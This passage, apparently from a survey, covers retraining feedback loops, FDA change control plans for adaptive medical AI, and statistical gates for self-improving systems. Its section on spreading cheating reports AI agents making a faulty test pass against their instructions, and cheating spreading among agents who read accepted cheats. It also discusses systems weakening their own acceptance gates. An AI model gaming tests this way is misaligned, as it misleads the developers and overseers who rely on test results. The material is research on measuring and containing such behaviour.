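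Both outcomes are possible in a loop with a single number. Suppose the model is an estimate of an average, and using it makes the actual average 10 plus *a* times the estimate. Each new estimate is then 10 plus *a* times the last. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the loop is certain to converge if *a* is between −1 and 1.

| Number of retrainings | Estimate if a = 0.5 | Estimate if a = 1.1 | Estimate if a = −1.1 |
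|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | −1 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 159 | −7.6 |
| 50 | 20.00 | 11,639 | −554 |

For a = 0.5, the estimate settles at 20. For a = 1.1, it grows without limit, but it is still much easier to predict than the logistic map, which is bounded. An initial error of one millionth takes about 121 retrainings to reach 0.1, and by then the estimate has passed nine million.

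*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the example with a = −1.1, pooling data from the last two rounds is enough to make the estimate settle, at about 4.8. With a = 1.1, the estimate still diverges, because the old data move it in the same direction as the new data.

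A loop can converge and still be unsafe. With a = 0.95, the estimate settles at 200, which is too high if the specification requires it to stay between 0 and 50. The estimate will stay in that range if it starts there and a stays between 0 and 0.8, since 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. This bound holds even if a changes at every retraining. The convergence theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data and that the retraining procedure never changes. A system that rewrites its own training procedure violates the second assumption.

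### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes retraining has no stable forecast to converge to. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because each forecast causes the opposite outcome.

A system can deliberately make forecasts about itself wrong if it can read them. Suppose a forecaster must announce by six o'clock whether a heater will be on at seven. The heater's controller reads the announcement and does the opposite, so the forecaster is wrong whatever it announces. Keeping the announcement secret does not help if the controller contains a copy of the forecaster and can run it on the controller's own program in time. The same diagonal argument proves the halting problem undecidable.

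*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) works out this argument for laboratory equipment. In the proposed experiment, a forecaster predicts which of two detectors a photon will reach, and a controller adjusts the apparatus to send it to the other. The forecaster must always finish before a deadline, and the controller must be able to run the forecaster on a description of the current experiment and act on the answer during the same run. Choosing the forecast at random doesn't help, because the controller reacts to whichever answer the forecaster gives.

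The theorem guarantees only that every forecaster fails on some system, and a forecaster may still be right about most others. Wani and colleagues propose preventing a forecast based on a system's description from influencing the system's actions in the same run. The system may still react to its sensors, record the forecast or use it in later runs.

Letting the system read a forecast does not always make the forecast wrong. In the retraining loop with a = 0.5, a forecast of 20 comes true because people act on it. The monitor that switches the heater off at 23.7 degrees needs no forecast, so it still works with a contrary controller.

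*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the reasoning behind the Vingean principle as a proof that people cannot predict every decision of a system smarter than themselves. The proof does not account for predicting a system by running an exact copy of it. Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. For example, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves but could predict that it would try to win.

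### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read one another's work also form a feedback loop. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of which used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

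When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the increase from 7% came from the instructions. Teams were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 agents given this instruction cheated even when they worked alone. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, adding one to a file that had none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. For an older model, gpt-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

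Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

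These agents did not rewrite their own code, and their weights stayed fixed. Only the work they read changed, so a gate that examined only changes to code and weights would have had nothing to reject. Testing agents one at a time misses this effect because it removes the feedback. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have measured 7% and could not have inferred 94% from that result. Vaid recommends that tests let agents see the graded work of others.

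It is unclear how long the effect lasts. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents solved two problems in one conversation and had no teammates' work to read during the second. They cheated on the second problem in 70% of cases if they had seen an accepted cheat during the first, and in 32% if they had not.

Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop the spread.

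## Medical software approved together with its future changes

Diagnostic software would also form a feedback loop if its manufacturer kept retraining it on the patients it examined, because its results affect which patients get further tests and treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell, has historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) points out that this gives up a main advantage of machine learning, the ability of a model to improve as data accumulate. A locked model can also become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

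The FDA can approve the first version of medical software together with a plan for changing it. It does this because a separate review of every significant update would delay improvements for patients, but without any review of updates, the software in use may no longer be the product that was approved.

### From a discussion paper to a law

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on this idea. A manufacturer would submit a list of the changes it expected to make and a protocol for making them safely. In its 2021 action plan, the agency acknowledged that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*).

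In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a manufacturer make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already approved. The FDA issued draft guidance on such plans for AI in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. In August 2025 it replaced this with a new edition (FDA, 2025) that keeps the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the new edition for manufacturers. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law.

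### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to list a limited number of specific changes that they can test. Examples are retraining on data from more patients to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every copy will get the same update, and whether people or software will carry it out.

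For each listed change, the modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the new version. The protocol fixes the acceptance criteria in advance, and a version that fails them may not be released. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version.

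The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since two changes that are harmless separately may do harm together.

A plan therefore combines two kinds of bound. The description limits which versions the device can become, and the protocol checks each one. A manufacturer generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself. However, the manufacturer runs the checks. The FDA reviews the method beforehand and does not intend to review the updates made under it. The main deterrent against cheating is legal, since a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal to sell and the FDA can have it seized.

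### Changes that need a new submission

A change under a plan must leave the device's intended use the same. A significant change needs a new submission if the plan does not list it, or if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol when making it. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices:

| Software | Change within its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing too much sensitivity | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
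| Analysis of skin lesions for doctors | Running on phones whose cameras meet a set specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Detection of misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

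In the first example, the manufacturer retrains the alarm as planned and finds that the alarm can now also predict instability. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new submission. In the ventilator example, the change is on the list, but the approval depended on testing it in a particular way.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases. When the scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which is sometimes fatal. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes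 an update under this plan.

Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. The software combines the outputs of the two networks. If any of the three added values is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

The team tested version 2 on the same 300 patients the company had used to test version 1. The developers had not trained either version on any of these patients. Specialists had diagnosed each patient after discussing the case, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of them. Of the 300 patients, 83 had the disease.

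The acceptance criteria covered sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears. Sensitivity had to be significantly above 30% and specificity significantly above 80%. The team also had to show that, after allowing for chance, neither was more than 10 percentage points lower than in version 1.

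| Measure | Required | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

Version 2 passed, with sensitivity 3.6 percentage points higher than version 1's (95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher). This is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse, but weak evidence that it is better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version found only 11.8% of cases.

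A 10-point margin is wide for software that finds 41% of cases, but the fixed minimum is stricter. To show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity is above 30%, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 found.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because a difference in results cannot come from a difference between two groups of patients. But the second test is not independent, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. If the company also chose later updates by their results on these 300 people, the results would become a less reliable guide to how the software performs on other people.

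### Few plans so far, and none yet under EU device law

The FDA authorised 168 devices with machine learning in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the public summaries of 28 of them, or 16.7%, included a change control plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so these figures may understate later demand.

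*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 such devices had been authorised since 1995 by June 2026, and that devices on the market are still generally locked. Even a device with a plan is usually locked between updates. Fibresolve, for example, does not learn from the patients it examines, and its developers replaced one fixed version with another. The FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself, but suggests that manufacturers clearly limit the range of these updates.

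Medical AI in the European Union must comply with both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Medical Device Regulation does not yet provide for such predetermined changes, so an update that is exempt under the AI Act can still count as a significant change to the device and require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell static models.

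In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform that would add change control plans to medical device law. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in late August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices until August 2028. It also lets the Commission relax those requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

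Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposed plans but point out that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee. The plans do not suit a model that learns continuously, or an agent that consults a medical database. Such an agent's advice can change whenever someone adds an article to the database, even if the manufacturer changes nothing.

### How acceptable updates add up to an unacceptable one

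A device can also deteriorate even when every update follows the plan and passes its test. ContaCT, which the FDA authorised in 2018, alerts specialists to signs of a blocked artery in brain scans. In its manufacturer's evaluation, its sensitivity was 87%. Suppose a plan allowed each update to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the version before. Ten updates could then reduce sensitivity to 67%, and the software would miss 330 of every 1,000 blockages instead of 130.

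Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug research. Trials sometimes test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each successful drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the drugs can get steadily worse. Software is more vulnerable because manufacturers can change it faster and more cheaply.

The loss of 20 points is a worst case. A proper test allows for chance, so a version that really is 2 points worse will usually fail it. Versions with smaller losses are more likely to pass, and those losses also add up. A manufacturer could cause them without intending harm, for example by switching to a cheaper model that uses fewer measurements or by repeatedly fitting its models too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues add that drug companies have modified products for commercial reasons, such as keeping prices high.

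Comparing every update with the original ContaCT would prevent its sensitivity from falling below 85%. However, if earlier updates had raised the sensitivity to 95%, later ones could lose the whole gain and still pass. The FDA recommends comparing each version with both the original and the latest one, but this would only slow the decline, since five updates that each lost 2 points would lower the sensitivity from 95% to 85%. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. Once a version with 95% sensitivity had been approved, no later one could fall below 93%, apart from errors in the tests.

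US law has a safeguard against similar creep between products. Many devices get clearance because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a pre-approved plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless the changed version has since passed its own review.

### Approval policies in simulation

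Feng and colleagues simulated several policies for approving updates automatically. One policy accepts every update and another accepts none. The rest accept an update only if it is better on sensitivity or specificity and at most 5 points worse on the other. They differ in which earlier versions they compare the update with.

Two of the policies limit how often errors occur. They compare each candidate with all the versions approved so far, and count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any of them. The first, aACP-BAC, keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to at most 0.2. It does so with a risk budget. Each test uses up part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. The second, aACP-BABR, also enlarges the budget when a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues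 proved that both policies keep their error rates within the set limits if the patient population stays the same.

They then ran each simulation 50 times. For the first two, the table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end. For the other two, it gives the average over the whole period, which also reflects how quickly a policy lets good updates through.

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse (end) | Updates get better, then alternately worse and better (end) | Retraining on more and more data (whole period) | Each update much better (whole period) |
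|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Accept everything | – | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between candidates. Comparing each candidate with the latest version approved about nine of these updates, and both measures fell by about 7 points. In the second simulation, comparing with the original version did badly because, once the software had improved, a candidate much worse than the current version could still beat the original. This policy approved about 42 updates.

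The two policies with error limits did well in both cases. Feng and colleagues conclude that these policies prevent bio-creep without much loss of useful updates. That is true compared with the other tests, but when a model simply retrained on more data and nearly all the updates were good, accepting every update gave an average sensitivity almost 10 points higher.

The protection also does not last indefinitely. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals in 15 rounds still permits about one every 75 rounds, or roughly one every six years if updates are monthly. A longer window would make bad approvals rarer but also block more good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

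A changing patient population is a bigger problem. In the last simulation, the accuracy of every version rose and fell over time, and each candidate was worse than the current version on average but better at certain moments. aACP-BAC approved some of these candidates at the wrong moment, and sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original software. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies how to control errors when the data shift in this way.

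A gradual decline after release can easily go unnoticed. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture it, because a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. Their system, AEGIS, tests each update and monitors the version in use. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. When a retrained version reached only 70.2%, AEGIS referred it to clinicians because it was more than 1.5 points below the first. In the next round, however, AEGIS approved a version with 69.7%, which shows that a fixed reference prevents gradual decline only if every update has to meet it.

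In the final round, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately corrupted the data. AEGIS rejected the new version after its sensitivity fell to 42.8%. The version already in use also failed on this data, so rejecting the update left the hospital without a working model.

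## Statistical tests that decide which changes to accept

The approval policies that Feng and colleagues simulated for medical software spread a fixed risk budget over many statistical tests. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to any system that proposes changes to itself. The original Gödel machine needs a proof that a change is useful, whereas a Statistical Gödel Machine needs test results that would be very unlikely if the change were useless. Because this evidence is weaker than a proof, the designers accept a small probability, such as 5%, that the system will ever adopt a change that is not an improvement.

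### A budget for false acceptances

The designers choose a source of tasks and a score between 0 and 1 for each task, such as 1 for a correct answer. A version's utility is its average score over that source. A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts a candidate whose utility is no higher than the incumbent's. Each attempt to change the system goes as follows:

1. The system tries out as many changes as it likes on development data and picks one candidate.
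2. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The gate sets aside part of the risk budget for this attempt and records the amount.
4. The gate draws fresh tasks, runs both versions on each task and compares the scores.
5. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent. The gate has used up that part of the budget whether or not the candidate passes.

The tasks have to be new because choosing candidates by their scores on the development data favours lucky ones. Suppose 100 candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and chance moves each measured gain by about one percentage point. The top scorer will typically appear to be about 2.5 points better than the incumbent, but this advantage disappears on new tasks.

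Let α₁ be the error level for the first attempt, α₂ for the second, and so on. Whatever happened in earlier attempts, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes test k with a probability of at most αₖ. Let N be the number of false acceptances in the system's lifetime. The expected value of N is the sum of the probabilities of a false acceptance at each attempt. If any false acceptance occurs, N is at least 1, so the probability of this cannot be greater than the expected value of N:

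P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

This is the union bound. It does not require the attempts to be independent, which matters here because each candidate depends on the results of earlier decisions.

The levels must add up to no more than the budget, even if the number of attempts has no limit. One suitable choice is

αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K levels add up to 0.05 × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always below 0.05. The first three levels are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the tenth is 0.045%.

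There is therefore at least a 95% probability that every accepted change raises the utility. Small losses cannot add up as in bio-creep, because the gate makes no allowance for loss. The protected part includes the scoring rule, the test data, the test code and the budget record. Wu and colleagues stress that failed and interrupted attempts also count, and that restarting the system must not reset k to 1.

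### How many comparisons a test needs

A useful gate must also be likely to accept real improvements. Suppose a candidate's true gain is μ, and the designers will tolerate a probability β of missing it. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the two versions on n tasks, where

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of 2 percentage points and a 90% chance of detecting it, this gives:

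| Attempt | Error level | Sufficient number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 126,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 158,000 |

The error level shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but ten times as many attempts add only about 33,000 comparisons to each test. Detecting a gain of 1 point instead of 2, however, takes four times as many comparisons.

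These numbers allow for the noisiest possible scores. If two versions get different results on only a tenth of the tasks, an ordinary sample-size calculation gives about 2,600 comparisons for the first attempt.

The amount of computation also depends on what the system is changing. To compare two trained models, the gate runs both on the same task. If the change is a new *training procedure*, a certificate for one trained model gives no assurance about the procedure that produced it, so each comparison means training a model with each procedure and scoring the results. Even 2,600 comparisons would require 5,200 training runs.

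A test with a fixed sample size wastes data when a candidate is obviously better, so Wu and colleagues also describe a test that the gate can check at any time. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction, say 20%, on the candidate at each comparison. A win for the candidate multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the expected amount never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The gate can accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches that threshold, which is 40 units on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth.

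*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies the same kind of test to changes that agents make to themselves. According to the paper, self-evolving agents have so far accepted changes based only on a measured average, without accounting for chance.

### What the gate achieved in experiments

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues used a program that estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into strips. Each change altered the number of strips, and a version's score was the share of 36 curves whose area it estimated accurately enough. They could calculate every version's true score, so they knew which acceptances were false. They tested each gate in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. All the gates except the last began by screening each candidate on eight tasks.

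| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the risk budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

No false acceptances in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. The second test clearly helped, although it needed about nine times as many comparisons as screening. The risk budget added nothing, since an ordinary 5% test for each candidate did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate estimates, screening alone also made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as the other two tests.

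The second experiment simulated a mix of candidates, some strongly beneficial, some weakly beneficial, some with no effect, and some harmful. Wu and colleagues again ran each gate 2,000 times. In the table, utility is the running total of gains and losses from the candidates accepted during a run.

| Size of a strong gain | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Useful changes accepted per run | Average final utility |
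|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% level each time | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Risk budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% level each time | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | Risk budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

Here the risk budget reduced false acceptances, but almost all of those it prevented were of changes with no effect. Even without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. When strong gains were only 0.10, the budget reduced the system's improvement by about three quarters.

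Part of this loss came from the size of the stake. With a stake of 20%, a win followed by a loss turns 1 unit into 0.96, so a gambler betting on a candidate with a gain of 0.10 or less tends to lose money even though the candidate is better. At the tenth attempt, the test had a 4.6% chance of accepting such a candidate. But even the best possible test would have had only a 14.6% chance, because the simulation allowed at most 512 comparisons per candidate.

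In the third experiment, a system actually trained and replaced a model. Wu and colleagues first trained an image classifier on photographs from 100 categories. In each of two rounds, the system trained three copies of the current model further, with different learning rates, and chose the copy that did best on development data. The gate then compared this candidate with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 photographs.

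In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent was right on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher than the incumbent on the development data. On the fresh draws, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the incumbent 405 times, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of photographs, the original model scored 65.36%, the accepted model 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%, so the rejection reduced accuracy by only 0.04 points. Each test took about half a minute, while the training took about four hours.

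Two rounds are too few to measure an error rate, and a 5% test would have made the same two decisions. The paper's first version, from October 2025, reported more successes, but the current version no longer counts several of them because the data do not support accepting those changes. In one case, 25 pairs of training runs showed an average gain of 2.35 points, but the lower confidence bound was far below zero.

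### Reusing the same test data

Fresh tasks for every candidate are expensive when people have to write or label them. Wang and colleagues prove that a gate can keep reusing one set of test data if it also limits which models the system can reach. As in their theorem on learning guarantees, the union of all the model families the system can reach must have bounded capacity.

They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family contains a model to match each possible yes-or-no labelling. In their polynomial example, the learner labels points on a line according to whether the polynomial is positive or negative at each point. Polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. With degree 9, the learner can fit any labels on ten points, including random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that it has learned anything. Without a cap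 on the degree, it can fit any labels on any number of points, so no amount of data can guarantee a good result for every possible source of data.

The capacity limit has to apply to the union of all the model families the system can reach. A family with a single model has a capacity of zero, but a system that can move between enough such families can fit any pattern.

Their gate has two parts. The capacity part accepts only models from a fixed set with capacity at most K, which the designers choose before they look at the test data. The validation part requires the candidate's measured error to be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the improvement the designers want, and ε is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every model in the set is within ε of its true error. If so, then

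true error of candidate ≤ measured error of candidate + ε ≤ measured error of incumbent − ε − τ ≤ true error of incumbent − τ

So every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of acceptances. If the error starts at 30% and τ is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 30 changes. A single error probability covers the whole set of models, so the gate doesn't have to divide it among attempts.

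However, ε is roughly √(K/n) for n test examples, ignoring constants. An ε of one percentage point therefore requires about 10,000 examples for each unit of capacity, or about 100,000 examples for polynomials of degree 9. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers usually has a capacity of at least a million, so it would require about ten billion examples or more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often learn well from far fewer examples than such worst-case theorems require. But they argue that there is no general guarantee this will continue for a system that can keep enlarging its own family of models.

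To stop the system from weakening the gate, Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only edits to it that preserve the capacity limit.

### Whether the improvements must come to an end

A gate with a finite risk budget has to become stricter with every attempt. Scrivens argues that such a gate must eventually stop a system from improving unless it can prove changes safe. In this model every change is either safe or unsafe. Let δ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and t the probability that it accepts a safe one. If the test results of safe and unsafe changes overlap, then

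t ≤ Cδ^β

where C and β depend on the overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. When δ gets smaller, this upper limit on t does too. If the gate lowers δ in proportion to 1/k² at attempt k, for example, both the total risk and the expected number of useful acceptances are finite.

Suppose the gate receives one score for each change, safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones, and the values of δ add up to 1 over the system's lifetime. Scrivens calculates that even the best possible gate would then accept about 9 out of 100 safe changes, 33 out of 10,000, or 87 out of a million.

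Wu and colleagues prove a similar result in a few lines. They assume that no test result is more than C times as likely for a good candidate as for a useless one. If the gate accepts useless candidates with a probability of at most αₖ, it then accepts good ones with a probability of at most Cαₖ, so the expected number of acceptances is at most C times the risk budget. With ten win-or-loss comparisons per candidate, C is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a budget of 5% allows at most 51 acceptances on average. With 512 comparisons, C can be as large as 2⁵¹². The theorem still implies that acceptances will end, but the bound is too large to be useful for estimating when. The assumption about test results is stricter than Scrivens's, but the theorem holds for every way of dividing a finite budget, whereas Scrivens's has exceptions when δ falls very slowly.

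Both results assume that the evidence for each candidate is limited. A gate can avoid the limit in these results by making more comparisons for later candidates. With the sample sizes calculated above, a candidate that is 2 points better has a 90% chance of acceptance at every attempt, while the total risk stays below 5%. The number of comparisons per test grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Scrivens's conclusion that the limit applies regardless of "data availability" is therefore too strong. But more data do not help if safe and unsafe changes produce the same test results.

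Scrivens also measures usefulness by the number of safe changes a gate accepts, whether or not they improve anything. By this measure, a heating controller that moved a threshold up and down by a hundredth of a degree forever would be infinitely useful. Improvements of a fixed size, by contrast, must eventually stop, whichever gate the designers use. On a score from 0 to 100, for example, a system can gain 2 points at most 50 times.

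### A proven safe radius

Scrivens's proposed alternative starts from a setting already shown to be safe by some margin m. If a change of one unit in the setting can alter the behaviour by at most L, then every setting within a distance of m/L is also safe. The gate only has to measure how far the candidate is from the known setting.

This works well for Bresolin's thermostat. If the heater switches off at 23 degrees and the relay responds 0.05 time units late, the room reaches at most 24.26 degrees, which leaves a margin of 0.74 degrees below 25. Raising the threshold by one degree raises this maximum by 0.99 degrees, so m/L is about 0.74. The controller may therefore raise the threshold to about 23.7 degrees, the same limit the direct calculation gave.

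The safe-radius rule sorts changes into two classes, as a classifier does, although Scrivens presents it as an escape from a limit that applies to classifiers. It escapes the limit because it uses the full settings and no unsafe setting lies within the radius, so the assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap is false. Escaping the limit therefore depends on how much information the gate has, including knowledge of L.

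For small controllers of simulated robots, with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers, Scrivens (2026) calculates a value of L that is certain to be large enough in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*. The largest controller has a proven radius of 0.00003, compared with 0.024 when L is estimated from samples. For language models, Scrivens relies on estimates. The estimated values of m and L for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, imply a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All 50 settings tested inside the capped radius were safe, but this is little evidence of whether the radius of 97 would have been safe.

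The radius rule accepted all 500 changes tested on one simulated robot, while all 18 classifiers accepted some unsafe changes. However, the changes used to test the radius rule were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. When Scrivens tested the rule on changes as large as those used for the classifiers, it accepted none. In a further test, Scrivens chose changes to improve performance instead of choosing them at random. The robot improved by about 3% before it came close to the edge of the radius.

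To go further, the system can stop near the edge, check its new setting thoroughly and draw a new radius around it. Scrivens tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. Performance improved, but the arm moved closer to the obstacles. In a typical run, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten rounds, and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005. In one of five runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes out of 400. That cannot happen with correct values of m and L, so at least one of the two estimates must have been wrong.

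Scrivens also used this method while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The thorough check consisted of ten harmful requests, and the model passed it all 42 times. When Scrivens repeated the training with a check of 50 requests, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version also failed. The distance rule accepted about three quarters of the training steps in both cases. A safe radius is therefore unreliable if the check on its centre misses unsafe behaviour.

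### Why progress can stall near the top

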